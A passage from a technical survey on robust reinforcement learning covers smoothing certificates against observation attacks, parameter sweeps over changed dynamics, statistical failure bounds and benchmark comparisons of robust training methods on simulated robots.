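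A share of 0.984 is much weaker than it looks, because it leaves about 16 actions without a guarantee in a 1,000-step game. Even if only two actions were possible at each of those steps, the game could go 65,536 ways, and most of them lead to frames that the bounds have not covered. A low share can also be misread. In Road Runner, the bounds cover less than half of the actions, yet the attack achieved nothing, so either the attack was weak or the bounds were loose.

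Zhang, Chen and colleagues concluded in 2020 that certifying the return was impossible for most tasks, because the dynamics and rewards are too complex. Within about a year, two groups had found a way to certify it by running the task many times instead of analysing it.

### Hiding the error in noise

Kumar and colleagues' *policy smoothing* adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the policy sees it, including during deployment. If an attacker shifts an observation slightly, the noisy result could easily have occurred without the attack, so the policy's behaviour can't change much.

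Suppose that the policy takes a single reading and succeeds whenever the noise is below some threshold. If it succeeds with probability $p$ when there is no attack, the threshold is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An attacker who adds $B$ to the reading lowers the probability of success to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma)$. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other rule with the same $p$ loses more.

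Over a whole run the argument is harder, because the attacker can watch what the controller does and adapt. After the first step, the attacked readings no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution. Kumar and colleagues prove that the same bound holds anyway. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the attacker's change to the observation at step $t$, and let $p$ be the probability that the smoothed policy reaches some target return when nobody interferes. Then

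$$\Pr[\text{target reached under attack}] \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big) \quad\text{whenever}\quad \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\epsilon_t\|^2} \le B$$

The bound is the same as if the attacker had used the entire budget to change one number in the first observation. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which an attacker reaches this bound exactly, so a better bound would need assumptions about the game.

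Suppose a smoothed policy with $\sigma = 0.2$ returns at least 200 in 99 per cent of runs and never has a negative return. Its expected return under attack is at least 200 times the guaranteed probability of still reaching 200. That is at least 100 as long as the probability is at least one half, which means $B \le 0.2 \times 2.326 \approx 0.47$. The last column gives the same total spread evenly over 200 steps.

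| Total error $B$ | Guaranteed probability of reaching 200 | Guaranteed expected return | Error per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.990 | 198 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.966 | 193 | 0.007 |
| 0.20 | 0.908 | 182 | 0.014 |
| 0.47 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.033 |
| 0.80 | 0.047 | 9 | 0.057 |
| 1.00 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.071 |

These numbers fit CartPole, a simulated pole on a cart that earns one point for every step the pole stays up, with a maximum of 200 in the version that later tests used. The second column is then a lower bound on the chance that the pole stays up for the whole run. This is much closer to a safety guarantee than the discounted returns of earlier sections, because the return here is undiscounted. However, the bound covers only 200 steps and does not prove stability.

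The probability $p$ has to be estimated from test runs, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level. Kumar and colleagues use 10,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence. Their general method bounds the entire distribution of returns at once, so even 10,000 perfect runs support only $p = 0.986$, which lowers the budget for half the return to 0.44. An exact binomial bound on the probability that a run reaches 200 gives $p = 0.9997$ and a budget of 0.69 from the same runs.

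The budget covers the whole run, so the guarantee weakens as runs get longer. A sensor that reads 0.05 too high for 200 steps uses up $0.05 \times \sqrt{200} = 0.71$ of the budget, and the guaranteed return is about 23. After 1,000 steps, the total is 1.58 and almost no return is guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues mainly tested a version of Pong that ends after one point, typically about 100 steps. They also tried the full game and found that the certificates did not scale to its length.

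The budget grows in proportion to the noise level $\sigma$ as long as $p$ stays the same. But $p$ falls when the observations become too noisy for the policy to use. In CartPole, a run ends when the pole leans by 12 degrees, about 0.21 radians, so noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ is about as large as the failure limit unless the observations are rescaled first.

### Certified tasks and values

Kumar and colleagues tested smoothed policies on CartPole, one-point Pong, 250 steps of Freeway, and Mountain Car with a 999-step limit. On CartPole and Pong, the smoothed policy's certified return against any attacker was higher than the return an undefended policy achieved under one practical attack. When they attacked the smoothed policies, those policies earned much higher returns than were certified. They could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak.

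Wu and colleagues' CROP framework, which appeared in the same month, certifies the return in several ways. One method bounds how fast the average return can change as the readings shift. For returns between 0 and 200 and $\sigma = 0.2$, the standard form of this bound lets the average fall by up to 798 points per unit of total error. In the example above, it would guarantee 118 at a total error of 0.1, where the other bound guarantees 193. A second method certifies a percentile of the return instead of the average. In the example, the median is guaranteed to stay at 200 until the total error reaches 0.47, but has no guarantee beyond that point. According to Li and colleagues' summary, CROP also has a local method, which smooths the values of the actions in each state and then searches through the action changes an attacker could cause. This gives an absolute lower bound, not a statistical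 one, but the search has the same branching problem as in Bank Heist.

In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) keep the certificate of Kumar and colleagues and train a policy that scores better on it. In a discrete task, a false reading does harm only when it changes which action has the highest value. CAMP therefore penalises the policy network when its best and second-best actions have similar values. This penalty made the network overestimate values, so a second network learns the values without the penalty and the policy network imitates its choices.

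CAMP's certified returns were higher than with noise training alone in all five tasks, by up to a factor of two. The gain was largest on CartPole with five frames of observation and $\sigma = 0.4$, for total errors between 0.2 and 1.0, and smaller on Atari games. CAMP took about twice as long to train in most tasks (28 GPU hours against 13 on one-point Pong).

On CartPole, the smallest gap between the two highest action values over 10,000 runs was zero for the baselines and at most 0.0002 for CAMP, while the values themselves can reach the tens. So even CAMP has states where a tiny error changes the action. A proof that required every action to stay the same would fail, but the return certificate still holds because it allows some actions to change.

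Li and colleagues (2026) extend smoothing to the risk-sensitive objective from the previous section, applied to the return of a fixed-length run. They replace the set of possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to handle, made up of every distribution over runs within a certain distance of the clean one. The lower bound remains valid because the larger set includes all the possible attacks. Computing it then requires a search over two numbers and an average over sampled runs, with a margin for 99 per cent confidence.

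The derivation assumes that the attacker disturbs only the first observation, which would be a serious restriction by itself. But for the two measures of total error used in the experiments (the sum of absolute errors and the root of summed squares), the result of Kumar and colleagues implies that an attacker who spreads the budget over the run can't shift the distribution of runs any further than one who uses it all on the first observation.

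Policies trained with moderate risk aversion mostly had higher certified returns than risk-neutral ones, even when the certificate itself was risk-neutral. Too much risk aversion lowered the certified returns again. A machine replacement problem suggests why. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse policy uses a lower threshold. A somewhat wrong wear reading is then less likely to change the decision, but a very low threshold wastes money on repairs.

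The last column of the next table gives the total error at which a result that the smoothed policy achieves in 99 per cent of clean runs might drop to 50 per cent. This figure depends only on the noise level, while the certified values also depend on how well each policy performs under the noise.

| Source and task | Observation | Noise level $\sigma$ | Total error for even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
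| Wang and colleagues, CartPole | 4 readings | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.47 to 2.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, highway driving | Motion of nearby cars | 0.4 to 2.0 | 0.93 to 4.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist | 84 × 84 pixels, 0 to 255 | 12.75 and 25.5 | 30 and 59 |
| Li and colleagues, Lunar Lander | Motion of the spacecraft | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, CartPole | 4 readings | 0.2 | 0.47 |
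| Li and colleagues, machine replacement | Wear, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The Atari budgets are tiny. Changing every pixel of one 84 × 84 frame by a single grey level uses 84, more than the 59 allowed for the whole game at the higher noise level. In the tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the attacker could make that change in every frame. Their action bounds therefore cover errors that continue indefinitely, while smoothing covers a limited total that the attacker may concentrate on the most important moments.

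### Why the guarantee stops at the dynamics

A smoothing certificate applies only to the noisy policy, so it no longer holds if an engineer switches off the noise to improve performance. It covers a total observation error over a run of fixed length, from the same starting conditions as the test runs. Kumar and colleagues also assume that the attacker alters each frame once, when it arrives, and cannot change the controller's memory of it afterwards. Most importantly, the machine must respond to each action exactly as it did in the test runs.

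That last condition comes from the proof, which compares the probability of a run with and without an attack. Write $s_t$ for the true state, $o_t$ for the noisy observation and $\mathcal{N}$ for the Gaussian density. The ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\prod_t \frac{P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})} \cdot \frac{\mathcal{N}(o_t;\, s_t + \epsilon_t,\, \sigma^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o_t;\, s_t,\, \sigma^2)}$$

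The policy's action probabilities are the same in both cases and have already cancelled. The attacker does not change the environment, so the first fraction is always 1, however complicated the environment is. Only the Gaussian terms remain, and the designer, who added the noise, knows them exactly. The method therefore works on an Atari game without any model of the game.

If the dynamics change, the probabilities in the numerator of the first fraction differ from those in the denominator, so they don't cancel. The ratio then depends on the unknown difference between the real machine and the simulator. Injected noise doesn't limit it, because a designer can add noise to a sensor reading at every step but not to the mass of a load. If the simulator is deterministic, the ratio can be infinite, because a slightly heavier robot can reach states that the original never would.

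The one exception is a change that a false reading could imitate, as the rod shows. If the true growth factor is 2.6 instead of 2, the tilt with $k = 1.5$ moves exactly as it would on the original rod with a sensor error of $-0.4x$. A certificate on the tilt would cover this change as long as the equivalent sensor errors stay within the budget. Starting from a tilt of one degree, their combined size is 1.1 degrees after five steps and 5.8 after twenty, and it keeps growing as the rod falls. For most machines, even this limited coverage is unavailable, because a false reading can't imitate changes such as a more slippery floor.

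## How is robustness to changed dynamics measured, and what can a parameter sweep prove?

Certificates for corrupted observations no longer hold when the machine's dynamics differ from the simulator's. To measure how well a policy performs with a heavier load or on a slippery floor, researchers usually run a *parameter sweep*. They freeze the trained policy and test it in simulators whose physical constants they vary step by step.

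### How a sweep works

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, published a set of simulated robots together with a standard procedure for sweeping them. For a hopping robot it goes as follows:

1. Choose the constants to vary. The hardest version of the test varies three: the friction of the floor, the mass of the torso and the mass of the thigh.
2. Choose a range for each constant. Friction runs from 0.1 to 3.0, around a nominal value of 1.0.
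3. Lay an evenly spaced grid over the ranges. Each combination of values is a *cell*, and eleven values per constant give 1,331 cells.
4. Train the policy from several random seeds. Zouitine and colleagues used ten.
5. Run every policy several times in every cell, here five, and keep the constants fixed during each run.
6. Reduce the returns to one or two numbers.

With eleven values per constant this takes 66,550 runs for each training method, or about 18 hours at one second a run.

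Four summaries are common: the mean over all cells, the worst cell, a low percentile (for example, the return that 90 per cent of cells exceed), and the share of cells in which the return is above some threshold, which on a two-dimensional plot is an area. They can disagree. Suppose that a tester varies one mass and gets these returns from two hypothetical policies:

| Mass, relative to nominal | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
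| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 300 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 | 450 |
| Policy B | 550 | 650 | 700 | 650 | 550 |

| Summary | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 710 | 620 |
| Worst cell | 300 | 550 |
| Cells above 500 | 60% | 100% |
| Cells above 800 | 60% | 0% |
| Worst cell, masses from 0.75 to 1.25 only | 900 | 650 |

Policy B is more robust by its worst cell, but not if the tester narrows the range, and the choice of threshold can favour either policy. Rankings in real comparisons also depend on the measure. In the tests by Zouitine and colleagues, RARL did better than ordinary training in the worst cell on all five robots, but worse on the mean over cells on three of them.

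### Seeds, noise and the order of averaging

Percentiles may also be taken over training runs rather than conditions. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different seeds, sorted them by return, and plotted the result, so their low percentiles reflect unlucky training runs. RARL had the higher mean return over the 50 hopper policies, but the best hopper policy came from ordinary training, with 3,614 against 3,590 for the best RARL policy.

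The order of averaging also affects the worst-case score. Suppose one seed produces a policy that scores 1,000 with a light torso and 0 with a heavy one, and another seed produces the reverse. Averaging over seeds first gives 500 in both cells, so the worst cell is 500. Taking each policy's worst cell first and then averaging gives 0, which is the figure that matters to anyone deploying a single policy.

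Noise lowers the measured return of the worst cell. Suppose a policy has a true return of 1,000 in all 1,331 cells, with a standard deviation of 200 between runs. With five runs per cell, the standard error is about 90, and the lowest of the 1,331 averages will typically be near 700. A policy whose returns vary widely between runs can therefore look sensitive to changed dynamics when it isn't, and a finer grid exaggerates the effect. The tester can correct this with few extra runs by rerunning the worst few cells with fresh random draws and reporting the new averages.

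Scores from different robots need a common scale before they can be averaged. Zouitine and colleagues set ordinary training to 0 and a strong robust method to 1 on every task. When those two methods score almost the same, this scale magnifies the noise. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, for example, domain randomisation scored 0.04 ± 4.1. Ranking the methods on each task avoids this problem but doesn't show how far behind a method is.

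Missing runs can also go unnoticed in a ranking. *RE-SAC* (2026), a study of bus fleet control, ranks four algorithms in simulators with altered body mass, inertia and joint damping. On one robot, three of the five seeds gave no valid number under the most extreme body masses, and the ranking uses only the other two, even though a robustness test is meant to cover such conditions.

### Choosing the range

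A tester who knows where two methods perform differently can choose a range that shows the difference, and this needn't be dishonest. In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) tested policies that use as little information as possible from their observations. They changed mass and friction much more than earlier work had, because ordinary reinforcement learning already coped with the smaller changes. Some of the earlier tests were therefore too easy to separate a robust method from an ordinary one. But the sweep covered only heavier bodies and slipperier contacts. Eysenbach and colleagues also say that policies limited to little information often get less reward on the training task, so the ordinary policy may do better in a narrow enough range around the nominal simulator.

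One way to avoid cherry-picking a test range is to reuse another paper's. Herremans and colleagues gave this reason for testing their hopping robot on the mass and friction changes used by Pinto and colleagues. Reusing a range helps only if the range is a good one. In the range that Zouitine and colleagues list for the hopper, the torso mass runs from 0.1 to 3.0, but its nominal value is 3.53, so every test uses a lighter torso than the one an ordinary policy trained on.

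Varying more constants is another safeguard. *RE-SAC* began with one severe test of changing gravity. After review, it added 240 training runs with the other three kinds of change, and it reports that the wider sweep gave "a more conservative picture" than gravity alone.

### Tuning on the test

Every training method has settings that the designer must choose, such as the strength of the adversary. If the designer picks them by their score on the sweep, the sweep no longer measures performance on unseen conditions. For example, if twenty settings are equally good and the sweep measures each with a standard error of 50 points, the highest score will be about 93 points too high on average. Methods with more settings to tune benefit more from this bias, and robust methods usually have more than ordinary ones.

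*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* explains why designers are tempted to tune on the parameter sweep. They normally pick the training settings with the highest return, but a high return against a weak adversary means little. Vinitsky and colleagues instead chose their settings by mean score on a grid of mass and friction values, and saved eight other conditions for the final test. These held-out conditions mattered for the hopper, where the grid alone would have made training with a single adversary look slightly worse than training with none.

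What a sweep shows also depends on whether it varies the same constants as training did. Domain randomisation over friction and mass trains on the same settings that a friction and mass sweep tests, and if both use a uniform distribution, its training objective is the sweep's mean. RARL trains against forces, so a sweep over mass tests it on a change that was absent from training. Sweeping the training constants shows whether training worked, while sweeping others shows whether the robustness carries over to new changes. The second test is closer to what matters in deployment, because the real machine will differ in ways that nobody listed.

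Designers can't assume that robustness to one kind of change carries over to another, or even that a method is strongest against the kind it was made for. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, compared methods over 273 perturbed conditions and found that a method's intended target does not reliably predict where it does best. They report that the ranking also depends on the task, the specific perturbation and how it is applied. Their overall score averages over conditions of one kind, then over kinds, then over tasks. This stops a kind of change with many test settings from dominating, but failing completely in one condition out of twenty lowers a policy's score only slightly.

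### What the cells leave out

A sweep evaluates the policy only at its grid points, so drawing conclusions about the points in between requires a bound on how fast the result can change. For the rod on a motor with $k = 1.5$, the tilt is multiplied by $a - 1.5$ at every step, so this multiplier changes by the same amount as the growth factor $a$. If we test $a$ at the seven values from 1.7 to 2.3 in steps of 0.1, every value in that range is within 0.05 of a tested one. If the multiplier is at most 0.8 in all seven tests, it therefore can't exceed 0.85 anywhere in the range. Researchers rarely have such a bound for a neural network policy on a robot whose feet hit the ground, where a small change in mass can make the robot stumble.

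Testers often vary one constant at a time, which misses failures that occur only when several constants change together. The rod stays up if its growth factor rises from 2 to 2.3 and the motor works at full strength. It also stays up if the growth factor stays at 2 and the motor delivers only 80 per cent of each push. In both cases the tilt shrinks by a fifth at each step. With both changes together, the tilt is multiplied by $2.3 - 0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.1$ at each step, and the rod falls.

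Even a complete grid may cover only constants that stay put. Take a closed loop with two state variables and one physical constant $\theta$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_{t+1} = A(\theta)\,x_t, \qquad A(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2\theta \\ 2(1-\theta) & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The *spectral radius* of $A(\theta)$ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If $\theta$ is fixed, the state grows or shrinks by this factor per step in the long run. Here the spectral radius is $0.5 + 2\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$, and the loop is stable if it is below 1. In the table, both state variables start at 1.

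| Setting | Long-run factor per step | Larger state variable after ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\theta = 0$ throughout | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| $\theta = 1$ throughout | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| $\theta = 0.5$ throughout | 1.5 | 58 |
| $\theta$ alternates between 0 and 1 | 2.1 | 2,127 |

The loop is stable at both ends of the range but unstable for every $\theta$ from 0.07 to 0.93. A tester who checks only the ends may wrongly conclude that the whole range is stable. A grid of eleven values would reveal the instability.

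No grid reveals the last row. Suppose that $\theta$ can only be 0 or 1, because an arm either carries its load or doesn't. Two cells then cover every possible setting, and both are stable. But if the arm picks up or drops the load at every step, the state grows by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps:

$$A(0)\,A(1) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

has an eigenvalue of 4.49. With $\theta = 0$ the first variable feeds the second, and with $\theta = 1$ the second feeds the first. If the setting is fixed, the variable that does the feeding halves at every step and the growth soon stops. Switching lets each variable build up the other in turn.

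A parameter sweep can miss the harm done by dynamics that change during a run. Iyengar showed that an opponent who changes the dynamics mid-run does no more harm than one who keeps them fixed, but his fixed opponent can choose a different setting in each state, whereas a sweep uses one setting for all states. Zouitine and colleagues make a related point about their robots, whose uncertainty sets are not rectangular, and suggest also testing each trained policy against an adversary that acts during the run.

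How fast the constants change is therefore part of the condition under test. In the example, the state has shrunk by the end of each spell under one setting if every spell lasts at least five steps. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) scores the same policies by the worst cell of a fixed grid, by the mean over that grid, and by the worst case when the constants may drift a little at each step. Chen and colleagues' software can also vary a perturbation's severity during an episode or apply it intermittently. A certificate can cover every rate of change. The rod's proof does so because the single function $V = x^2$ works for the whole range of growth factors. No such function exists for the two-variable example, because it would prove that switching is harmless, which is false there.

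### The cost of a grid

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of constants. Eleven values for each of ten constants make $11^{10}$ cells, about 26 billion. Running one policy once in each cell, at one second per run, would take more than 800 years of computing. Ten is a modest number of constants for a robot, since every moving part has its own mass, friction coefficient and damping. Published sweeps therefore seldom vary more than two or three constants together.

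### What random trials can prove

Instead of visiting every cell, a tester can draw the constants at random and count failures. Suppose that a policy fails in a share $p$ of the conditions in the distribution from which the tester draws. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5 per cent, a clean record counts as evidence against $p$. So after $n$ runs without a failure, with 95 per cent confidence,

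$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 runs the bound is 0.99 per cent. The formula does not include the number of constants, so the bound is the same for ten constants as for one. The argument also holds without any knowledge of the policy, the simulator or the physics. It applies to returns as well: with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 1 per cent of further runs will score below the lowest return among the 300.

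A single failure raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the tester then needs 473 runs in total, with no more failures, to bring it back below 1 per cent. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

The bound is a real guarantee, and a third party can repeat the test. But it holds under conditions that testers can easily break.

A laboratory must fix the policy and the definition of failure before the runs. Suppose it tests twenty policies, each of which fails in 1 per cent of runs, and presents one that completes 300 runs without failing. Each policy has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, but the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, the laboratory must require about 600 clean runs instead of 300. A designer who repairs a policy after a failure must also start counting again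 with new draws.

The bound applies to one finished policy. Robustness papers often train five policies and run each one 20 times per condition, as Chen and colleagues did. As with Kim and Sreenath's quadrotor, a policy that succeeds in all 20 runs may still have a failure rate as high as 14 per cent. The number of training seeds limits what the paper can claim about the training method. If all five training runs produce a good policy, the chance that the next one will not may still be as high as 45 per cent, or 26 per cent after ten good runs.

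Most importantly, the bound applies to the distribution that the tester drew from. Suppose that a policy fails only when all ten constants lie in the unfavourable half of their ranges. That happens in one draw out of 1,024, so a test of 300 runs has about a three in four chance of missing it. The failure rate of about 0.1 per cent is accurate for a fleet whose constants vary independently in the same way, but the policy fails every time on a robot whose ten constants are all unfavourable.

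The bound carries over to another distribution only if the difference between the two distributions has a known limit. If no condition is more than ten times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the test rate, so 300 runs without a failure support a bound of 10 per cent. If use includes conditions that could not have occurred in the tests, such as icy floors when the tests had only dry ones, no such multiple exists.

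The smoothing certificates of Wang and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2026) also start from sampled runs, and a theorem extends the result to attacks that did not occur in those runs. The theorem covers only false observations, so for changed dynamics the bound holds only for the distribution the tests were drawn from.

### Searching for failures

Most random draws produce harmless conditions. A tester who suspects which conditions cause failures can draw them more often and correct for this afterwards. In the example with ten constants, suppose the tester picks the unfavourable half of each range with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. All ten now come out unfavourable in 10.7 per cent of the runs, and each failure counts with weight $(0.5/0.8)^{10} \approx 0.009$. The estimate is still correct on average, at 0.1 per cent. With 300 runs its standard error is about a sixth of its value,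 a precision that would take some 37,000 plain draws. *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification* (Ghai, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) mentions several methods that similarly seek out rare failures to estimate their probability. The gain in precision depends on guessing the direction correctly. If the tester favours the wrong halves, failures become rarer than under plain draws, and the test will probably return an estimate of zero.

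An optimiser can search for the settings in which a policy does worst. One widely used method, CMA-ES, tests a batch of settings drawn from a Gaussian distribution, keeps those with the lowest returns, and moves and reshapes the distribution around them. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* uses it to look for the constants that lower a policy's return most. The same study repeats the experiments with a plain grid in place of the optimiser, and notes that the grid will not scale to more constants. A grid can show whether the search found the worst setting when there are two or three constants, but with ten it is too large to run. Because the search moves towards settings with lower returns, it can easily miss a narrow band of failures, such as a resonance, surrounded by settings in which the policy does well.

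Training a new adversary against a frozen policy, as Curi and colleagues did, is also a search, but over disturbances that react to the state. Such searches show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst they find. Their runs can't be included in the failure count, because the 300 runs have to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and an optimiser chooses each batch based on the results of the last. A sensible tester searches first, fixes the problems found, and then draws fresh random runs for the count.

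Ghai and colleagues prove a stronger result about a search, for linear systems with quadratic costs. Their algorithm, MOTR, attacks a controller whose internals it can't see, during a single run. Each disturbance is a weighted sum of the controller's last few commands. After every step, MOTR uses the known system matrices to calculate the cost that any other weights would have caused, then picks the weights that would have caused the highest total cost so far, with a little randomness added. Picking them amounts to maximising a quadratic function inside a ball, which can be done efficiently although the function isn't concave.

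Over $T$ steps, the shortfall in damage relative to the best fixed weights is at most proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on the shortfall per step therefore shrinks to zero, and is roughly ten times smaller for a run a hundred times as long. This rules out one way a search can fail, by settling on a weak disturbance when a much stronger one of the same form is available.

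The comparison does not give the worst case, because it covers only disturbances of that form and holds the controller's recorded commands fixed, although the controller would have reacted differently to a different disturbance. Ghai and colleagues say that finding the best possible disturbance for an arbitrary controller is computationally infeasible in general.

In experiments, MOTR did more damage than sine waves, random gusts, gradient ascent and the disturbance that H-infinity theory prescribes. The H-infinity disturbance is optimal only if the controller also follows the H-infinity strategy, and most controllers don't. One test used simulated wind against PX4, a flight controller that many real quadrotors run. The theorem doesn't apply to this test because a quadrotor is not a linear system.

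## What do the measurements show about robustly trained policies?

RARL trains a controller against an adversary that pushes the robot. Pinto and colleagues tested it on five simulated robots: a pendulum on a cart, the half-cheetah, a swimmer, the one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. For each robot, they trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with TRPO, the ordinary learning algorithm that RARL builds on, all with standard masses and friction. They then changed the mass on four of the robots and the friction on three. They left out the swimmer because neither change affects it much, and they didn't vary friction for the pendulum because friction plays no part in balancing it.

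The RARL policies kept more of their return than ordinary policies did as the mass moved away from its training value. When the friction changed, the ordinary policies' returns fell significantly, while RARL's fell less. On the hopper and the half-cheetah, Pinto and colleagues also changed mass and friction together, and RARL scored higher for most combinations. They published these results only as plots, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

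The published numbers cover the unchanged simulator. They compare the best policy from each method, with the standard deviation of its return:

| Robot | Best ordinary policy | Best RARL policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2 | 354 ± 2 |
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 2 | 3,590 ± 7 |
| Walker | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

RARL also had the higher mean return over the 50 policies on every robot except the pendulum, where the two methods were about equal. On this evidence, training against an adversary doesn't lower the return in the nominal simulator and sometimes raises it. Later studies are less favourable. When Vinitsky and colleagues repeated the comparison with different settings, a single adversary made almost no difference on a grid of masses and frictions. Pinto and colleagues compared RARL only with ordinary training,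 so we can't tell from their results whether an adversary does better than randomising the mass and friction.

### How much ordinary training already withstands

A sweep can't show much benefit from robust training if ordinary policies cope with the whole range, so Eysenbach and colleagues tested larger changes than earlier work had. They found that ordinary training withstood the smaller ranges used by Tessler and colleagues in 2019 (not those used by Pinto and colleagues), but they report this in one sentence of an appendix, without figures.

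The ordinary algorithm had also changed since 2017. Eysenbach and colleagues built on SAC, which rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. Zouitine and colleagues cite research showing that this reward by itself makes policies more robust. RARL's lead over TRPO may therefore be smaller against a more recent baseline, but the published plots don't show by how much.

Eysenbach and colleagues did find a difference with the larger changes. Their method penalizes the policy for every bit of information that it takes from its observations and could not have predicted. On a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, policies with a tight information limit held up better than unrestricted ones when every body part became heavier or every surface more slippery. None of these policies had trained with changed masses or friction.

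A simulated driving task suggests why the method works. The policy needs more information when another car is within 15 metres, so a policy penalized for using information overtakes less often and leaves a longer gap. It earns less reward, but the situations it encounters are easier to predict. Eysenbach and colleagues think this loss of reward on the training task is probably unavoidable.

### A benchmark that reports the worst cell

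Zouitine and colleagues used the sweep procedure of their suite *RRLS* to compare several methods on five simulated robots, varying three masses or friction coefficients at once. Every method built on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and trained for five million steps.

The comparison covers ordinary TD3, domain randomisation, RARL, the noisy-action method of Tessler and colleagues, and M2TD3 (2022). In M2TD3, the adversary chooses the simulator's masses and friction directly. The value network also receives these constants as inputs, so it can learn how they affect the return.

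| Robot and summary | Ordinary TD3 | Domain randomisation | RARL | Noisy actions | M2TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, worst cell | −124 | 20 | 960 | −745 | 2,323 |
| Ant, mean | 2,600 | 7,501 | 4,651 | 4,198 | 5,577 |
| Half-cheetah, worst cell | −546 | 2,211 | −212 | −819 | 2,032 |
| Half-cheetah, mean | 2,351 | 6,170 | 207 | 1,389 | 4,001 |
| Hopper, worst cell | 69 | 245 | 170 | 6 | 274 |
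| Hopper, mean | 733 | 1,688 | 276 | 340 | 1,193 |
| Humanoid standing up, worst cell | 64,577 | 64,887 | 67,822 | 48,318 | 71,901 |
| Humanoid standing up, mean | 100,533 | 110,940 | 104,765 | 92,972 | 109,598 |
| Walker, worst cell | 114 | 1,318 | 360 | 16 | 2,214 |
| Walker, mean | 2,965 | 4,611 | 2,493 | 1,501 | 4,311 |

Domain randomisation, which optimises the mean, has the highest mean on all five robots, and M2TD3, which optimises the worst case, has the highest worst cell on four. Even so, M2TD3 has a higher mean than ordinary training on every robot.

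M2TD3's lead over domain randomisation in the worst cell is less secure than it looks in the table. With ten seeds, the difference is nearly ten standard errors on the ant and just under two on the walker. On the other three robots it is less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Domain randomisation's lead on the mean is much clearer. It scores 34 to 54 per cent higher than M2TD3 on the ant, the half-cheetah and the hopper, and each difference is more than four standard errors.

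In the worst cell, RARL scores higher than domain randomisation on the ant and the humanoid and lower on the other three robots. This comparison uses the scores reported by Zouitine and colleagues, who state the reverse in their text. RARL's mean score is lower than domain randomisation's on all five robots. Its half-cheetah policies average 207, less than a tenth of what ordinary training achieves.

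Even the best worst-case scores are low in absolute terms. M2TD3's score in its worst cell is between 23 per cent (hopper) and 66 per cent (humanoid) of its mean over the grid. A hopper policy that scores 274 in its worst cell is more robust than one that scores 69, but neither performs well.

### How the range affects the comparison

The extreme ranges in this benchmark put ordinary training at a disadvantage. The ant's torso has a standard mass of 0.33 and is tested from 0.1 to 3.0. Its front legs have standard masses of 0.04 and 0.06 and are tested up to 3.0, so one leg can weigh 75 times its normal value. Ordinary TD3 trains only at the standard values, so almost every cell in the grid tests it on a much heavier robot, while domain randomisation and M2TD3 have trained across the whole range.

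This is a fair test if the designer doesn't know the masses to within a factor of 50. If the designer knows them to within 20 per cent, most of the cells are irrelevant, and the results don't show which method would do best in the small region that remains.

The range also affects domain randomisation. Vinitsky and colleagues got good results with it on the half-cheetah only after they moved the friction range. Zouitine and colleagues tested it on the same robot, where it had the best scores for both the mean and the worst cell. They suggest that the half-cheetah is naturally well balanced and so gains little from cautious training, which may explain why domain randomisation keeps up with M2TD3 there. The robot still doesn't cope with every change, since the ordinary policy scores −546 in its worst cell.

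*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* reports another comparison on this family of robots, again with ten seeds and a grid to find the worst cell. Its method replaces the game between controller and adversary with a series of ordinary training problems, each with fixed dynamics. The method had difficulty reaching convincing worst-case scores on the ant, where M2TD3 has its clearest lead over domain randomisation in the other study.

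Curi and colleagues found a similar difference between average and worst-case returns when the adversary perturbed the robot's actions. The version of their algorithm trained without an adversary had a good average return but an extreme drop in the worst case. The full algorithm, RH-UCRL, mostly had the best worst-case return but little advantage on average.

### A benchmark with more kinds of disruption

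*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu et al., ICLR 2025) covers more kinds of disruption but measures them less strictly. Testers can combine disruptions from different parts of the loop. A disruption may be random noise, a deliberate attack, or a change in the robot's body or surroundings, such as a second robot arm that gets in the way. It may occur at every step or only occasionally.

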